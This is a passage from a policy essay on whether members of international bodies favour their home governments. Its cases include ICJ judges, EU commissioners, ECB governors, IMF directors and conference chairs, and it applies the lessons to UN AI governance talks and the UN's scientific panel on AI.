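In 13 of the 17 cases where both sides had a judge, the two judges backed opposite sides, and they can't both have been right. All but two of these 35 judges were ad hoc. In these cases, ad hoc judges voted against the country that appointed them four times, always in a unanimous decision, so none did so when another judge supported that country.

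Ad hoc judges may side with the governments that appointed them for reasons other than loyalty. A government picks its ad hoc judge after the dispute has begun, so it can look for a lawyer who already agrees with it. It can also choose a foreigner, as Ukraine did with Jean-Pierre Cot of France and Nicaragua did with Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria. Permanent judges, whom no government chose with a particular case in mind, seem to be more independent. Ma and Guo cite an older count by Il Ro Suh, covering 1922 to 1967, in which about 91 percent of ad hoc judges supported their governments, compared with about 70 percent of permanent judges.

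Individual judges can also depart from their governments' positions. In January 2024 Aharon Barak, Israel's ad hoc judge in South Africa's genocide case, voted for two of the court's six emergency orders against Israel. Julia Sebutinde of Uganda voted against all six, and Uganda's ambassador to the UN said her ruling did not represent his government's position.

Two partisan judges on opposite sides cancel each other out and leave the decision to the other judges, so a bias among the others would do more damage. *Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre, 2025) compared the judges' votes up to January 2023 with their home states' votes in the General Assembly. The judges split much as the states did, by how pro-Western their countries were, and those from more pro-Western states were less likely to favour an anti-Western party. *Birds of a Feather*, a dissertation on votes from 1946 to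 2015, likewise found that judges from militarily or regionally aligned countries voted alike.

This doesn't necessarily mean that judges take orders. Someone who trained in Beijing may sincerely hold a different view of sovereignty from someone who trained in Paris, and the court's statute requires the bench to represent the world's main legal systems. Dyevre also used only votes on which the judges disagreed, which leaves out decisions like the unanimous climate opinion. Findings on other kinds of similarity are less consistent. Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges favoured countries about as rich as their own, while Ma and Guo found no such effect.

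### Commissioners and the governments that nominate them

The European Commission proposes the EU's laws. Each member state nominates one commissioner, and the EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government. But a commissioner who wants another five-year term needs her government to nominate her again. In 2024 the French commissioner Thierry Breton resigned, saying the Commission's president had asked France to nominate someone else.

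*National actors in international organizations* (Thomson 2008) used more than 2,000 observations to compare the European Commission's position with those of the member states on 70 controversial proposals from 1996 to 2000. When governments decided by qualified majority, the Commission agreed relatively often with the home state of the commissioner in charge of the proposal. Under unanimity, every government has to accept the result, which may leave a commissioner less room to favour one of them.

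Thomson and Patrick Dumont later examined 359 disputed issues and again found that the Commission tended to side with the responsible commissioner's home state. This "national Commissioner dividend", as they call it, appeared in a broad range of circumstances. They also found that the Commission generally favoured closer European integration, so commissioners did more than pass on national demands.

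A commissioner may produce this pattern without meaning to help her country. Suppose a government with a large fishing fleet obtains the fisheries post for a politician who has spent years listening to fishermen. She may sincerely believe her proposal is best for Europe, because she knows the problems at home best. Her government has influenced EU policy by choosing her, without having to instruct her.

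Egeberg (2013) found that nationality plays only a minor role in the behaviour of the Commission's permanent staff, and that for commissioners it is one influence among many. Most of the staff owe their promotions to superiors in Brussels. National officials on loan to the Commission are less secure, since they will return to a ministry where what they did in Brussels may affect their careers. Policy & Politics' *The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission* (2015) describes a survey of about 400 of them, designed to find out when this prospect compromises their independence.

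### One interest rate for 21 countries

The Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro. It consists of the governors of those countries' central banks and six executives. EU law forbids all 27 members from taking instructions from governments and requires them to put stable prices in the euro area first. But a governor whose country is in recession might want a low rate even when prices elsewhere are rising quickly.

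The ECB does not publish members' votes, so researchers have to infer members' aims from the bank's decisions. In *Behind closed doors*, Hayo and Méon (2013) calculated the interest rate each member would want under a Taylor rule, a formula that derives a rate from economic conditions such as inflation. They then combined these rates under different assumptions about whether members pursued national or European objectives and whether they voted, bargained or followed the chair. The assumptions that best matched the ECB's actual rates were that members pursued national objectives and bargained, with influence in proportion to their countries' GDP.

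Still, bargaining of this kind can produce nearly the same rate as impartiality. Suppose the right rate for any economy is 1 percent plus one and a half times its inflation. A large country produces three-quarters of the area's output and has 4 percent inflation, so it needs a rate of 7 percent. Two small countries produce the rest and have no inflation, so they need 1 percent. If each governor argues only for her own country, with influence in proportion to output, they settle on 5.5 percent. Three impartial governors would also choose 5.5 percent, because the area's average inflation is 3 percent. If the governors arguing for their own countries had one vote each instead, the small countries would win and the rate would be 1 percent.

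The two kinds of council differ more when countries react differently to the same inflation. Hayo and Méon's result is therefore evidence about governors' aims, but much weaker evidence about whether those aims harmed anyone. It also suggests that partisans with suitable weights can sometimes decide much as an impartial council would.

Speeches are more direct evidence of what individual governors care about. *ECB Council Members' Objectives and Public Debt at Home* (Heinemann and Kemper, 2026) used language models to score 4,680 speeches by council members between 1997 and mid-2024, 2,196 of them by governors. When public debt rose in a governor's home country, the governor tended to talk less about stable prices and more about other goals, especially the distribution of income and wealth. A heavily indebted government benefits from low interest rates, so one would expect this shift if governors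 were considering their home country's interests.

Heinemann and Kemper compared each country with itself over time and allowed for conditions that affected the whole euro area in a given year. They found that only part of the change arose because governments with growing debts appointed governors with different views. The rest may come from sympathy for the government, or from seeing a debt crisis close up and learning something that applies elsewhere. Governors can also say one thing in public and vote for another.

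Hamza Bennani and Matthias Neuenkirch studied 1,618 earlier speeches for *The (Home) Bias of European Central Bankers*. Differences in the bankers' preferences and in their countries' growth forecasts both helped explain why some sounded more worried about inflation than others. Similarly, *Central Bankers as Migrating Birds* attributes how governors describe inflation to deep-rooted national preferences. A German governor may favour strict control of inflation because German economists have taught it for decades, even when a lower interest rate would suit Germany.

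Members are supposed to support a decision once it is made, whatever they said beforehand. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, quotes Wim Duisenberg, the ECB's first president, promising in 2002 that every member would defend decisions "as if he had been 100% enthusiastic about those decisions".

### Two masters at the IMF

Executive directors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) openly serve both the Fund and the countries that elected them. The Fund employs them to run its daily business, including approving loans to countries in trouble, but the countries that elected them expect directors to speak for them. Directors' terms last only two years. Congress has passed laws directing the American director to oppose certain loans, such as those to governments that grossly violate human rights.

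Each of the largest members has its own director, while most countries share one. Switzerland and Poland take turns supplying a director who also speaks for Serbia, Azerbaijan and several Central Asian countries. She must cast the group's votes as a block. If Poland wants a loan approved and Tajikistan does not, she can report both views but cannot split the votes. Her job includes representing foreigners, which is rare for an official, and they have some influence over her because they help elect her.

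Directors seldom take formal votes, so researchers have few votes to study. The best evidence on what a seat is worth comes from the World Bank, whose directors have a similar double role. Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker (2010) found that a developing country with a seat on its board received about $60 million more in loans from the bank's main lending arm, roughly doubling what it would otherwise have expected. They doubted that directors' votes explained the extra money and thought boardroom culture was a more likely cause. If directors do each other favours, countries still waiting their turn for a seat lose out.

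### Terms, secrecy and distance from home

The best evidence that the design of a post matters comes from the European Court of Human Rights, where each member country has one judge, who sits in cases against that country. Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), a study of the judges' dissents, found no sign that they systematically favoured countries with a similar culture or the same allies. But it found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to support their own governments.

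At that time Strasbourg judges served six-year terms and needed their governments' support to be re-elected. A reform in 2010 gave them a single nine-year term. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) reports that judges then wrote more separate opinions criticising the countries that had appointed them and fewer defending those countries. This is fairly strong evidence that a judge who cannot be reappointed is freer to criticise her government. The evidence for long terms is weaker, because the reform lengthened the term and abolished re-election at the same time. The judges themselves also changed over those years, and some countries' records got worse, which would have given any honest judge more to criticise.

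A single term doesn't remove every incentive. A judge who leaves at 52 may hope for a seat on her country's supreme court, whereas one who leaves at 70 probably won't be looking for another job. A government could therefore achieve some of the effect of the Strasbourg reform by nominating people at the end of their careers.

Secret votes ought to help because a government can't punish a vote it can't see. The EU's Court of Justice issues a single judgment with no recorded dissents, which partly protects judges whose governments can decline to reappoint them. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack (2017) argue that an international court can't fully combine judicial independence, accountability to governments through reappointment, and published votes, so a court whose judges can be reappointed has to hide their votes to keep them independent. The reasoning is convincing, and it fits the behavior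 of the Korean students who contributed least when teammates sat behind them. But direct evidence is scarce because secrecy also hides the votes from researchers, and Hayo and Méon's results suggest that it did not stop governors from considering their home countries.

Distance from the home government appears to make officials more independent, though few studies isolate its effect. Permanent judges at the International Court of Justice have been more independent than ad hoc judges, and Commission staff have been more independent than commissioners. In both comparisons, the more independent group was also selected differently, so whom governments choose may explain the difference as much as distance does.

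### National officials who meet for years

Most AI delegates will keep a national mandate, but some may work with the same foreign colleagues for years. In Brussels, the member states' ambassadors to the EU act under instructions and meet every week in a committee called Coreper to settle disputes before ministers have to. German officials used to joke that their permanent representative (*ständiger Vertreter*) had become a permanent traitor (*ständiger Verräter*).

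Jeffrey Lewis (2005) interviewed members of Coreper and concluded that they had adopted its habits. They explained their difficulties honestly, tried to accommodate a colleague with a serious problem at home, and avoided outvoting anyone if they could. An ambassador might tell the others which of her instructions her government really cared about, then argue with her ministry for more room to negotiate. Lewis compared these officials to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, because they had become committed to the group while remaining committed to their own countries.

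Jan Beyers (2005) studied national officials in the working groups below Coreper and asked whether they saw themselves as representing their country or a common European interest. Officials with more exposure to Brussels were not generally more inclined to take the European view. Their experience at home better explained their views. Liesbet Hooghe surveyed senior Commission officials in 1996 and 2002 and also found that most of their support for European integration came from experiences outside the Commission.

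Lewis and Beyers can both be right, because they studied different committees and looked for different changes. Coreper's ambassadors, whom Lewis studied, meet more often than the officials Beyers studied, discuss almost everything the EU does and can return a favour next month on another subject. They can learn to compromise without changing their loyalties. Part of what Lewis saw may also be long-term self-interest, as in repeated games, because an ambassador who does a favour now is more likely to receive one later.

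UN delegates working on AI have fewer chances to develop these habits. The Global Dialogue meets for a couple of days a year, and many governments move their diplomats to a new post every three or four years. A standing committee that handled AI incidents, chips and research together would give delegates more to trade and more reason to be honest. But although ambassadors in Coreper learned to care about each other's problems, nothing in this research suggests that they became more considerate towards people who had no representative there, such as Moroccans or people not yet born.

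### In the chair

A conference chair is usually a national diplomat, but the other delegations expect her to act for the whole meeting. She decides who speaks, hears in private what each side would accept, drafts compromises and judges whether there is consensus. Other members of her country's delegation normally argue the country's position in her place.

These powers let a chair help everyone and her own country at once. Suppose every delegation at the conference on testing AI models would accept a deadline of between three and seven days for reporting accidents, but each hides how far it would move. The chair, who has heard each delegation's limits in private, can rescue the talks by proposing any number in that range. If her country has a large AI company, she may propose seven to give the company more time. Jonas Tallberg (2010) studied chairs in several international organisations and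 concluded that they make agreements possible and also tilt them towards their own preferences.

Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, an Argentine diplomat, chaired the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol. On the last night, delegates were still arguing over emissions trading, which would let countries buy and sell the right to pollute. The United States insisted on it, while China and India objected. Estrada stopped the debate, returned with a short article that allowed trading but left the rules for later, and quickly declared it adopted. He also dropped a clause inviting developing countries to take on voluntary targets after several of them opposed it. That deletion suited many poorer countries and disappointed the Americans, who had got their way on trading. If the chair had been unwilling to force decisions, there might have been no protocol that night.

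Twelve years later in Copenhagen, the Danish hosts lost many delegates' trust within two days. The Guardian published a draft agreement that Denmark had shown to a small group of countries. According to an analysis by developing countries that the newspaper obtained, the draft would have let people in rich countries emit almost twice as much as people in poor ones in 2050. Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for the G77, accused Denmark of siding with the rich. The Danes said the text was only one of several papers for informal consultation. A chair has to test ideas on a small group before showing them to 190 countries, but she needs to choose a group that the others trust.

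AI talks have already given chairs a good deal of discretion. El Salvador and Estonia, co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, identified "emerging areas of convergence" in their summary, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Delegations from 163 countries were in Geneva, and the co-chairs had to decide which remarks amounted to convergence. One co-chair comes from a richer country and the other from a poorer one, so each has a chance to notice what the other misses.

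### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, so no government may instruct them. More than 2,600 people applied or were put forward. Three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO) reviewed them before Guterres made his recommendations. No more than two members may share a nationality, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

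The Associated Press reports that the panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Most members are AI experts, but one is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, complained of "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The UN would answer that complaint better by publishing the reviewers' reasons than by citing the number of candidates.

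The panel's independence is fragile when measured against the features that seem to protect judges. Its members serve for only three years and keep their jobs at home. Song runs an AI research institute in Shanghai, and a scientist in his position needs good relations with the authorities. Kumar teaches at a public university in a country whose government opposed the panel. Palmer has retired, so she probably has the least to fear.

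Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member to whom Ukraine objected, specialises in AI regulation and ethics. His ties to a state-owned bank are a better reason for concern than his nationality alone, since an employer can punish him for what he signs. But the same concern applies to other members, whether their laboratory depends on an American AI company or the Chinese state pays their salary. A fair rule would exclude people above a certain level of dependence, whichever government or company they depend on. When the Assembly created the panel, Denmark stressed on the European Union's behalf that the panel should be scientifically independent, according to the United Nations. Such a rule would help define what that independence requires.

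A biased adviser usually does less harm than a biased judge. Rulings by the International Court of Justice bind the countries in the case, and a central bank governor's vote can raise the cost of a mortgage in Lisbon. The AI panel can only report what researchers have found, and other scientists can check its report against the research. Its members also write their own conclusions, which gives governments less control than they have over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where member states approve the summary of each report line by line.

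Still, advisers influence decisions by choosing what to leave out and how strongly to word the rest. Suppose 39 of a panel's 40 members want to call a type of AI accident "a serious risk", but the other member, whose employer builds the systems involved, will accept only "a possible concern". If the panel requires unanimous agreement, delegates from 193 countries will read the weaker phrase without knowing why the panel chose it. If the majority can write the sentence and the dissenter can add a signed note, the delegates can compare the reasons for both phrases and look up who employs her.
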